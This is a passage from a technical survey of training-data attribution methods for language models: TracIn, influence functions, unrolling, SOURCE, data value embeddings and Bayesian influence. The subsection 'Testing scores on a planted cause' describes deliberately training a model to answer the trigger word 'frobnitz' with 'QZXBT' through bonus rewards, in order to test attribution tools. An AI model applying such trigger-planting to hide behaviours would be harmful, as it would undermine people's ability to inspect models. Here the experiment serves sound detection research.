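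That agreement is less surprising given that these runs ended after about 2 billion tokens, a period when word frequency and short phrases explain most of what a model predicts. When the influence of frequency peaked, the three properties explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The runs also stopped before induction usually develops, so they can't show whether the three designs go through later transitions in the same way.

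### Learning times along an axis of model size

Wang and colleagues trained 60 model variants with roughly 400 million to 6 billion weights on 10 billion tokens each, tuned the settings for each size, and kept the best results. They then fitted a sigmoid to each validation token's loss as a function of model size. They measured size as compute per token because many of their models use only some of their weights for any one token.

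The centre of this sigmoid is the model size, rather than the training step, at which the token's loss has fallen halfway between its two plateaus. As with training steps, the distribution of these centres had a long tail. Many tokens improve at small sizes, and fewer improve at each larger size. Combining this distribution with a single shared pulse closely reproduced how the average loss fell with model size.

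This doesn't show that a token learned late in one run also needs a large model, because two distributions can have the same shape even if the tokens come in a completely different order. To test this, one would rank the same tokens by learning time in one long run and by centre on the size axis, then compare the rankings among tokens of equal frequency. A close match would support the idea that larger models learn tokens in much the same order as smaller ones and mainly get further through it.

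The centres also depend on the amount of training text. Every model is trained on 10 billion tokens, which is about 25 tokens per weight for the smallest and fewer than 2 for the largest. A smaller model might still learn a token whose loss drops at 3 billion weights if it had more data. Wang and colleagues found a similar long tail when they fixed the size at 290 million weights and varied the training text from 1 to 35 billion tokens, so more data also lets a model of fixed size learn more tokens.

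### Choosing data with a small model's trajectories

If examples that improve together in a small model also do so in a large one, the small model's loss trajectories can guide the choice of training data for the large model. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) use this idea to select fine-tuning data in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*. They first fine-tune a small model on all the data and record the loss of every example (a whole training item, such as a mathematics problem with its solution) at a series of checkpoints. They then cluster the loss trajectories with k-means and draw examples evenly from the clusters, starting with the smallest. Finally, they fine-tune the large model on only the selected examples.

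Suppose three clusters have 10, 40 and 200 examples and the budget is 60. An equal share would be 20 each, but the first cluster has only 10, so S2L takes all of them and 25 from each of the other two. A random sample would on average contain about 2, 10 and 48 examples, so S2L gives much more weight to rare kinds of trajectory.

The justification is about gradients. If all examples in a cluster push the weights in nearly the same direction, a few of them can stand in for the rest. But similar losses alone do not guarantee similar gradients. If $\theta(s)$ is the path of the weights during training, the slope of a trajectory is

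$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\ell_i(\theta(s)) = \nabla\ell_i(\theta(s))\cdot\frac{d\theta}{ds}.$$

Two examples with identical trajectories must have gradients with the same component along the training path, but their gradients may differ or be opposed in any other direction. The argument needs further assumptions to rule this out, and others to link the small model's losses to the large model's. Sampling equally from each cluster also doesn't reproduce the full dataset's average gradient, because it changes how much each cluster counts.

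The method nevertheless worked well in the reported experiments. With 11% of MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems, it matched training on the whole set. Training Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, on 50,000 selected examples raised its accuracy on a hard mathematics test by 16.6 percentage points to 32.7%. The small model could be about 40 times smaller than the large one. On summarising clinical notes, training on half of the data gave better results than training on all of it.

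These results are about final accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that trajectories carry over between model sizes. Sampling rare kinds of example more heavily could help even if the large model learned them in a different order from the small one. A more direct test would cluster the examples separately in each model, count how many pairs of examples share a cluster in both, and compare that count with the count for groups matched for length and topic. The test would also need to be repeated in pre-training, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its abilities.

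### What a small model cannot show

A small model can show only the changes that happen at the losses it reaches. Xia and colleagues studied six tasks on which performance improves suddenly with model size, and found that accuracy rose steeply once validation perplexity fell below 8, or 3 bits per token. At that point, the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models began to separate the correct options clearly from the wrong ones. If a model's perplexity never falls below 8, its loss table won't contain this change, even if more checkpoints are saved.

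Small models can also get worse late in training because of their size. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size of Pythia they tested except the largest, which had 410 million weights. They connect this with earlier findings that small models reach a limit because their internal representations have too few dimensions for the vocabulary. If the losses on a group of tokens rise together in a small model, the cause may therefore be this limit rather than a training stage that larger models share.

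An improvement can mislead in the same way. Xia and colleagues generated text by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's and choosing among the tokens to which the small model gave the higher probability. The resulting texts were grammatical but odd, such as one that began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Models of every size at first assigned these texts increasing probability. That probability later fell in the larger models, but not in the 125-million model. The small model's loss table therefore shows steady improvement on these tokens and gives no sign that the trend reverses in larger models.

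One way to find tokens that a small model can't learn to predict is to take the lowest validation loss it reaches and list the tokens whose main drop in loss in the large model comes after the large model's validation loss has fallen below that value. The two models must share a tokeniser and a validation set, and the list will miss tokens that improve in several steps. For the listed tokens, both the checkpoints and the attribution scores have to come from the large model.

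## Scoring training examples over a chosen stretch of training

Once researchers know which tokens the model got better at predicting during an interval, they can score the examples it trained on in that interval. Researchers call most published scores of this kind "influence", although the scores measure different things.

### Three meanings of influence

Suppose a model reads an XML file full of repeated tags at step 1,500, during the induction transition, and the query is a later "Dursleys" in the *Harry Potter* paragraph. The file's influence on the query could mean any of three things:

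- *Interval contribution* is the part of the query's change in loss between two checkpoints that came from training on the file.
- *Final effect* is how different the query's loss would be at the end of training if the model had skipped the file at step 1,500 and read everything else as before.
- *Local sensitivity* is how the query's loss would respond at one checkpoint if the file had slightly more weight there. The model need not have read the file near that checkpoint, or at all.

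These can differ. The file may account for a real part of the drop in loss around step 1,500 and still have almost no final effect, because thousands of later files would have taught the model the same behavior. At step 100,000, when the model already copies well, giving the file more weight might leave the loss on the query unchanged or even raise it.

A stage transition is a change between two checkpoints, so interval contribution fits it most closely. Interval contribution also handles duplicates better than final effect does, because it scores each copy at the training step that used it. If the training set contains two copies of a text, each may have a final effect near zero because deleting it alone changes nothing, even if the pair matters a great deal.

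Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that an attribution question is incomplete unless it specifies what to perturb, what happens to the later data, and which outcome to measure. The later data don't depend on what the model has learned in ordinary pre-training, but they do in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own outputs.

Methods also differ in sign. In this section, a positive score means the example is helpful, as in most published formulas. The derivative in the opening section has the opposite sign.

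### Deriving the interval score

Suppose a model trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser. At step $t$ it reads a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples and moves the weights against their average gradient, scaled by the learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t = -\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t).$$

For a small step, as in POLCA, the query's loss changes by approximately its gradient times the movement of the weights. Substituting the movement gives

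$$\ell_q(\theta_t)-\ell_q(\theta_{t+1})\approx\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell_q(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t).$$

The right-hand side has one term for each example in the batch, so it divides the fall in loss among them. The interval score of $z$ adds up its terms over the steps between $t_1$ and $t_2$ at which the model read it:

$$C(z,q)=\sum_{\substack{t_1\le t<t_2\\ z\in B_t}}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\ell_q(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t).$$

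Suppose a model has two weights, the query's gradient is (2, −1), and the training example's gradient is (3, 1). Their dot product is 6 − 1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient step on this training example alone lowers the query's loss by about 0.05. If the dot product were negative, the step would raise the query's loss.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this score as TracIn. It starts from an idealised version in which the model trains on one example per step, and that example gets credit for the exact change in the query's loss at that step. The credits of all examples then add up to the total fall in the loss. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that training on one example at a time would be far too slow in practice. With larger batches, there is no obvious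 way to divide the exact change among a batch's examples, but the first-order approximation can be divided because the batch gradient is an average of the examples' gradients.

The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss. Garima and colleagues checked the resulting error in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in loss at a step. One can run a similar check on a language model by adding up the scores of all examples in an interval and comparing the sum with the fall in loss recorded in the loss table. To estimate the sum, one can multiply the average score of a random sample of these examples by the number of examples in the interval.

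The score is also additive in the query. The average score over 400 query tokens is the dot product with their average gradient, so scoring a training example against a whole group takes no more compute than scoring it against one token. Similarly, the scores of all XML files in the interval add up to the contribution of XML.

### Replacing steps by checkpoints

The exact formula needs the weights at every step. Garima and colleagues replace them with $k$ saved checkpoints, in a version called TracInCP:

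$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell_q(\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\ell_z(\theta_{t_i}).$$

This assumes that the learning rate stays constant between checkpoints and that the gradients at a checkpoint resemble those at the step when the model trained on the example. Above all, it assumes that the model trains on every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints.

In the experiments of Garima and colleagues, the assumption about reading caused little error. Their main network made 270 passes through 50,000 small images, and every checkpoint came at the end of a pass. The network therefore read every image equally often between checkpoints, which only rescales the scores. Language models, however, often read their corpus only once. If a Pythia model reads a text at step 2,500 and never again, only the interval from step 2,000 to step 3,000 contains a step on that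 text. Summing over all 154 public checkpoints also adds a term for every other interval, even though the model took no step on the text in those intervals.

Interval contribution includes only the term for the interval in which the model read the text. The other terms are local sensitivities, and their sum does not measure the text's share of the fall in loss. They can show at which stages a kind of text would have helped, and Garima and colleagues accept this interpretation even for examples outside the training set.

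*Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy, even over the right interval. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured this loss of accuracy for a related score, described below. They retrained a Pythia model with 70 million weights over three stretches of training, saved every step, and compared exact scores with scores from the public checkpoints.

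| Interval | Correlation between exact and checkpoint scores |
|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.62 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.81 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.95 |

The weights change fastest early in training, so early checkpoints are the worst substitutes for the steps around them. The interval with the weakest agreement overlaps the induction window, which is another reason to train a new model with more closely spaced checkpoints, as Lee and colleagues did.

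One must also choose which end of the interval to take the gradients from. TracInCP uses the checkpoint after the example, while Nishida and colleagues use the one before. At the later checkpoint, the model has already trained on the example, which may have made the example's gradient smaller. If the two choices rank the training examples very differently, the checkpoints are too far apart for a reliable score.

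Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods of fast improvement were more informative about a whole run than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Late gradients are small, and a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. Different checkpoints also identified different examples. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the pictures and used TracIn to find them, the 30th checkpoint was better at finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th was better at finding mislabelled trucks. They suggest that the network learned these classes at different times.

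Some training examples have such large gradients that they score highly for almost any query. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes this as a known weakness of TracIn. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the gradients removes the effect of size and gives a cosine similarity. Cosines are useful for ranking examples by direction, but they don't add up to the change in loss, so working out how much of a drop came from XML requires the undivided scores.

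### Correcting for Adam

Nearly all large language models train with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the SGD formula describes steps that the model did not take. AdamW keeps a running average $m_t$ of the batch gradients and a running average $v_t$ of their squares. After small corrections for the start of training, marked by hats, it updates the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\rho)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

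where $\rho$ sets how strongly the weights decay towards zero and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

An example's gradient enters $m_t$ with weight $1-\beta_1$ at its own step, $(1-\beta_1)\beta_1$ at the next step, $(1-\beta_1)\beta_1^2$ at the one after, and so on. These weights add up to 1. With the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$, about 65% of the example's push arrives within ten steps. If the query's gradient and $\hat v$ hardly change in that time, the example's total contribution is approximately

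$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_j\frac{[\nabla\ell_q(\theta_t)]_j\,[\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)]_j}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\varepsilon},$$

where $j$ runs over the weights. This is the earlier dot product with each weight's term divided by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

The division can change the sign of a score. Let the query's gradient be (1, 1) and the training example's (4, −1). The plain dot product is 3, so the example looks helpful. If the divisors are 10 and 0.5, the corrected value is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, and the example is harmful.

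The correction needs $v_t$, which is part of the saved optimiser state. If only the weights are available, averaging the squared gradients of several batches at the checkpoint gives an estimate. Squared single-example gradients would usually be too large, because averaging over a batch cancels much of the noise. Even the corrected scores don't add up to the whole change in loss, because weight decay moves the weights without any example being responsible, and gradients from before the interval still affect its first few steps. The formula also ignores the example's own effect on $v_t$, which changes the size of later steps.

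### The classical influence function

The classical influence function describes a model at the end of successful training. Let $J$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples, and suppose the weights have reached a minimum $\theta^*$, where the gradient of $J$ is zero. Giving $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum by some $\Delta$, which must satisfy

$$0=\nabla J(\theta^*+\Delta)+\frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla\ell_z\approx H\Delta+\frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla\ell_z.$$

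Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Solving for $\Delta$ and multiplying by the query's gradient shows that the query's loss falls by $\epsilon/N$ times

$$\nabla\ell_q(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta^*).$$

Unlike a plain dot product, the score weights the two gradients by $H^{-1}$. If the gradients have components $a_q$ and $a_z$ along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, that direction adds $a_q a_z/\kappa$ to the score. Flat directions count for more because the minimum can move further along them.

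At a checkpoint in the middle of training, the gradient of $J$ is not zero, and some curvatures are close to zero or negative. A curvature of 0.001 multiplies $a_q a_z$ by 1,000, so one nearly flat direction can dominate the score. A curvature of −0.05 multiplies it by −20, which makes a helpful example look harmful even though the checkpoint is not a minimum in that direction. Damping replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, which adds $\lambda$ to every curvature. With $\lambda=0.1$, the two multipliers become about 9.9 and 20.

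Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the checkpoint, so the damped score measures a kind of local sensitivity rather than where training would end up. As $\lambda$ grows, the score approaches the plain dot product divided by $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ controls how much curvature affects the score. Rankings should be reported for several values of $\lambda$. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) sets $\lambda$ to a multiple of the average curvature in each part of the network and tunes the multiple on held-out examples. The Bayesian influence function, covered in the next section, avoids inverting a matrix.

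Even with damping, the classical formula ignores when the model read each example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that trains on one dataset and then on another. The formula treats the final weights as the best ones for both datasets together, even if the model has forgotten much of the first. It also gives two identical examples the same score, even if the model read one at step 100 and the other at step 100,000.

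### Following an example through later steps

A method called unrolling estimates final effect by following the consequences of one example step by step. Leaving $z$ out of the batch at step $s$ shifts the next weights by $(\eta_s/b)\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s)$. At every later step, the shifted model has slightly different gradients, and these change the shift. To first order, step $k$ multiplies it by $I-\eta_kH_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of that batch's average loss. For a run that ends at step $T$, the rise in the query's final loss is therefore about

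$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell_q(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s).$$

In a direction with curvature $\kappa$, each step multiplies the shift by $1-\eta\kappa$. If $\eta\kappa=0.001$, about 37% of the shift remains after 1,000 steps and almost none after 10,000. If $\eta\kappa=0.00001$, about 90% remains after 10,000 steps. An example's lasting effect is therefore mostly in low-curvature directions, where later training shrinks the shift slowly.

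Replacing $T$ with the end of an interval gives the effect that leaving out $z$ has on the query's loss at that checkpoint. This can differ from interval contribution, which attributes to $z$ a fall in loss at the step that trains on $z$, even if later steps reverse it.

#### SOURCE

Exact unrolling needs the weights from every step. Bae and colleagues avoid this with SOURCE, which cuts training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE also assumes the gradients and curvature in a segment are independent of each other.

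One direction is enough to see what this achieves. Consider a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $\kappa$, in which the program draws examples at random. The expected push from $z$ at each step is $\eta a_z/N$, and every later step in the segment multiplies it by $1-\eta\kappa$. Adding up the pushes gives a shift of

$$\frac{a_z}{N}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta\kappa)^K}{\kappa}.$$

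With $\eta=0.001$ and $K=1{,}000$, a curvature of 10 gives a factor of 0.1, which matches the $1/\kappa$ of the classical influence function. A curvature of 0.01 gives 0.995, close to TracIn's $K\eta=1$, whereas the classical function would give 100. SOURCE therefore behaves like the classical function in steep directions and like TracIn in flat ones. It needs no artificial damping in flat directions because the segment's limited length restricts how far the weights can move.

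Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints. They tested the scores by retraining models on 100 random subsets of the data and checking whether the subsets' summed scores predicted the ranking of the results. SOURCE did better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages.

Gradients and curvature probably change most during a stage transition, so the transition should have at least one segment of its own. SOURCE averages over random data orders, and its scores don't show whether an example mattered more at the start or the end of a segment.

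#### Data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep the exact order of training. In the unrolling formula, everything except the query's gradient depends only on the training run. They compute that part once for each training example and call it the data value embedding, $e_s(z)$. The example's final effect on any query is then a single dot product with the query's gradient.

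To avoid computing Hessians, they approximate each one by products of the examples' own gradients. With $g_{t,y}$ for the gradient of example $y$ at step $t$, this gives

$$e_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\left[g_{s,z}-\sum_{t>s}\sum_{y\in B_t}(g_{t,y}\cdot g_{s,z})\,e_t(y)\right].$$

The program works backwards from the last step, where there is nothing to subtract. The formula also shows how later data replace earlier data. If the model trains on a text about quantum computing early and on many similar texts later, the later texts produce similar gradients, and the subtraction removes most of the early text's effect. A text keeps its effect if training includes few others on its subject.

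Wang, Song and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 410 million weights on 1% of its usual corpus. They divided each example's effect on the final model by the learning rate, then averaged the results over each batch. Data from a very short period at the start had a large effect. Data from the long stretch that followed had little, and the effect then rose gradually towards the end of training. They attribute the early peak to large gradients, which shift the weights so much that later training does not undo the change. Data from the low stretch have smaller gradients, and many later steps weaken their effect.

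They then tested whether the pattern was useful. Choosing better batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as choosing them throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. Choosing them only in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit.

But this finding is a poor guide to what caused a transition in the middle of training, because data from the transition can have a small final effect when the model would have learned the same thing from later data. The late rise also depends on where training stops, since no later steps weaken the effect of the last examples. In another experiment, the query was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game. After one pass through the data, a text about war history had a larger effect on the query than the matching text did. After the second and third passes, the matching text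 ranked first.

### When scores cancel

Suppose a group of training texts lowers a query's loss by 0.30 nats in one stage and raises it by 0.28 in the next, for a total score of 0.02. Another group gets the same total by lowering the loss by 0.02 in the first stage and having no effect in the second.

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Total | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
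| B | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A ranking by total ranks the groups equally and would probably leave both off a list of important data. But group A may be the main reason for the improvement in the first stage, and the best candidate for a retraining test. In Lee and colleagues' toy network, "dog" likewise first helped and then harmed "sparrow".

The total is also much less certain than the individual stage scores. If each of group A's stage scores could be off by up to 10%, the total could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.08, so we can't tell whether it is positive or negative, even though the sign of each stage score is clear.

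Scores from different stages can cancel in the total, so it makes sense to report each stage's score and to give the sum of their absolute values beside the total. The boundaries between stages should come from the loss trajectories, because moving them until the scores look most opposed will produce some opposition even in pure noise. Contributions can also cancel within a stage if the interval is too long, and halving the interval is a simple way to check.

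In single-pass training, the model reads each text once, so each text has only one interval contribution. Cancellation can then occur between texts of the same kind, such as XML files, or between one text's local sensitivities at different checkpoints.

### Scores without a query

Nishida and colleagues measure influence without choosing a query. An example has a high score if its update moves the weights towards their final values $\theta^*$. For an example that the model read between checkpoints $c$ and $c'$, their approximation is equivalent to

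$$2\,\Delta_z\cdot\left(\theta^*-\frac{\theta_c+\theta_{c'}}{2}\right),\qquad \Delta_z=-\eta\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_c),$$

which compares the example's push with the direction from the midpoint of the interval to the final weights.

They applied it to 18 Pythia and PolyPythias runs with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, using texts that each model actually read in each interval. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the average score was highest around step 40,000. Almost no texts pushed the weights away from their final values before step 70,000, but 8% to 10% did near the end. Literature was more prominent among the high-scoring texts early in training, and science and computing were more prominent later. The changes came in broadly the same order in the other runs, except for one that had loss spikes, but several came later in smaller models. Changing the data order altered the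 pattern somewhat more than changing the starting weights.

This does not show that the models learned their early abilities from literature. Two sets of weights can be far apart and make the same predictions, so moving towards the final weights need not lower the loss on anything. When Nishida and colleagues computed TracIn-style scores for four subjects, the results depended heavily on the subject, and the change from literature to science did not appear consistently. The scores also depend on the endpoint. Using step 140,000 instead of 143,000 hardly changed the ranking, but much earlier endpoints changed it a lot. To study one transition, it might make more sense to use the checkpoint just after it as the endpoint, and a query on which the model improved during the transition.

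### How accurate the scores are

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimated final effects with real ones. They retrained models after leaving a single example out of the step at which the model had read it. They divide the errors into three types:

- *Configuration errors* come from a formula that does not match the actual training, for instance in the optimiser, the data order or the learning rates.
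- *Algorithm errors* come from the mathematical approximations, chiefly the first-order expansion.
- *System errors* come from rounding and from graphics cards that do not repeat a calculation exactly. They were comparatively small, and also affect the retrained models.

The most important configuration error was using an SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version of unrolling, AdamW-influence, that tracks a change through the weights and AdamW's two running averages. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and real effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

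| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

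When the researchers trained the digit networks with SGD instead, the SGD formula did better, so the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimiser.

After this correction, most of the remaining error came from the first-order expansion. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the training set from 512 to 1,024 sequences lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. Based on their batch size and number of passes, these runs took only about 48 and 96 steps. A run through a stage transition takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so estimates of final effect may be much less accurate for such runs.

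Short intervals are more promising. AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when they came very close to the end of the run, at all three learning rates tested on the digit networks. This supports scoring a transition in short pieces, each with its own checkpoint. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error in each example's score that requires no retraining. Its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 on the digit networks, so it could help identify less reliable scores.

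#### Testing scores on a planted cause

A score that ranks examples accurately on average may still miss the ones responsible for a particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests this with BehaviorTrace, a set of evaluation tools for reinforcement learning. A rollout is a response that the model generates during training and for which it receives a reward. Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short phase of ordinary training introduced the link, and a bonus reward then reinforced it in some rollouts during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. The rollouts that received the bonus were a known cause of the behaviour, because in a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without them had weakened it in all three runs, while removing equally many random rollouts had not changed it.

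The targeted scores identified boosted rollouts about as well as ranking by gradient size alone, which makes no reference to "QZXBT". About 40% of the targeted scores' top-ranked rollouts were boosted, compared with 9% by chance. Ranking by gradient size achieved 42%, 40% and 39% in the three runs, and matched or beat the best targeted score in two of them. Both kinds of score mainly separated steps with a learning signal from steps without one. In this kind of training, a group of responses that all receive the same reward produces no gradient, and the bonus made rewards within a group differ.

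Within the early steps, no method did noticeably better than chance. This was partly inevitable, because the first test used one gradient for all the rollouts in a step. Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each of a set of newly generated responses and controlled for their fluency under the model. A targeted score ranked a response with "QZXBT" above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where guessing gives 50%. With a fresh set of responses, the 62% fell to 53%, so relying on one lucky run could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

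Single tokens gave a more consistent result. In all three runs, the gradient of "QZXBT" had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.11 and 0.30, with a query gradient taken from real responses. It did not match a query in which "QZXBT" was artificially placed at the start of the reply. This is a good reason to use real tokens in context as queries and to score positions within a training text as well as the whole text.

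The experiment covers one invented trigger in one model, and the link between rewards and gradient size does not exist in pre-training. The control is still useful there. If ranking texts by gradient size gives the same "causes" of a transition as the interval score, we can't conclude from the score that those texts have anything to do with the query.

Reinforcement learning also has the problem Rege describes, because without a certain rollout, the model would have generated different responses later. Rege gives an example in which a training observation is helpful if the later data stay fixed but harmful if the model collects them again. None of the scores in this section includes a training example's effect on which data the model generates later.

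### Reducing the cost

Most of the computation for an interval score goes into the gradients of the training examples. A Pythia model trains on 1,024 sequences per step, or about a million between two public checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Computing a gradient for each sequence takes about as much computation as repeating that part of training. A random sample of 10,000 sequences takes about 1% as much and is large enough to compare common kinds of text, but not to find the highest-scoring individual sequences.

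Training already computes these gradients and then discards them. *Traceprop* is a tool that records a compressed copy of each one during training, along with curvature statistics. In fine-tuning runs of Pythia with 1 billion weights, this added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the best set-up of LogIX, an existing tool. With 6.9 billion weights, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. On a transformer small enough to retrain hundreds of times, the two tools' scores were equally accurate. The paper also reports that with a Pythia model of 160 million weights, the methods were indistinguishable, and attribution found mislabelled or deliberately planted examples no better than gradient size or simple similarity did.

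Such records also help with an interval score because they hold the training gradient from the exact step at which the model trained on the text, so only the query's gradient has to come from a nearby checkpoint. The queries can be chosen after training, which suits a transition that nobody expected. However, the tests used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the overhead for full pre-training is unknown. Random compression also mixes the weights together, so the program must apply Adam's per-weight division before compressing. Deng and colleagues avoid the mixing by keeping a random selection of weights instead.

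| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | How much did reading this example change the query's loss between two checkpoints? | Close checkpoints, data order, learning rates, and $v_t$ for Adam | One gradient per scored example |
| TracInCP over many checkpoints | The same if the model reads every example once per interval; otherwise summed local sensitivity | Several checkpoints and learning rates | One gradient per example and checkpoint |
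| Damped classical influence function | How sensitive is the query to this example near one checkpoint? | One checkpoint, a curvature estimate and a damping value | One gradient per example, plus the curvature |
| SOURCE | What is the final effect of an example from a given segment? | A few checkpoints (six in the tests) and their curvature | Gradients and curvature at each checkpoint |
| Data value embedding | What is the final effect of reading this example at this step? | Gradients recorded at every step of an SGD run, or of an Adam run treated as one | 171 GB of records for 1% of Pythia's corpus; very fast queries |
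| AdamW-influence | The same, for a model trained with AdamW | The same records plus both running averages | About three times the computation and working memory of the SGD version |
| Distance to the final weights | Does this example push the weights towards where they end up? | Checkpoints and data order, but no query | One gradient per scored example |

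## Measuring how influence changes at a stage transition

A score summed over a whole run can hide opposite effects from different stages, so tracking influence through a transition requires a score that works the same way at every checkpoint. The classical influence function is a poor fit because it assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss. Lee and colleagues instead used the Bayesian influence function (BIF), which randomly perturbs a checkpoint's weights many times and measures which examples' losses rise and fall together. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version for single checkpoints.

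### Influence as a covariance of losses

If a small random change to the weights raises the loss on one token, it often raises the loss on related tokens too, because the model uses some of the same weights to predict them. A training step that lowers the loss on one of these tokens should then lower it on the others.

To turn this into a measure of influence, we replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over many sets $w$, in which sets with a low training loss are more likely. Giving a training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ multiplies the probability of each $w$ by $e^{-\epsilon\ell_z(w)}$, apart from a constant, and so favours weights that predict $z$ well. The average loss on a query $q$ becomes

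$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\ell_q]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell_q\,e^{-\epsilon\ell_z}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\epsilon\ell_z}]}.$$

The BIF is the derivative of this average at $\epsilon=0$:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,q)=-\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_z\ell_q]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_z]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_q]\big)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_z,\ell_q).$$

Suppose the losses on $z$ and $q$ are 2 and 1 for half of the sets of weights, and 4 and 3 for the other half. The losses are either both 1 below their means or both 1 above, so their covariance is 1 and the BIF is −1. A negative BIF means $z$ is helpful to $q$. This sign convention matches the derivative in the opening section but is the opposite of the one in the previous section.

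Kreer and colleagues show that, near a minimum, the largest term of the BIF is the damped classical influence function. The smaller terms, which the classical function leaves out, depend on how the two losses curve.

### Sampling the weights around a checkpoint

The distribution has to stay close to the checkpoint, or the scores would describe a different model. For a checkpoint $\theta_t$ and an average training loss $L$, it has the form

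$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\left(-\nu L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-\theta_t\rVert^2\right).$$

The setting $\nu$ acts as a number of training examples, and a larger value confines the weights more strictly to regions of low loss. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights are tied to the checkpoint and plays the same role as the damping constant in the classical influence function.

A method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws samples from this distribution. It starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

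$$w_{s+1}=w_s-\frac{h}{2}\Big(\nu\,\nabla L_B(w_s)+\gamma\,(w_s-\theta_t)\Big)+\sqrt{h}\,\xi_s,$$

where $h$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the average loss on a random batch, and $\xi_s$ is fresh random noise for every weight. The gradient moves the weights towards low loss, the second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. Lee and colleagues used a variant that, like Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight to the typical size of its gradients.

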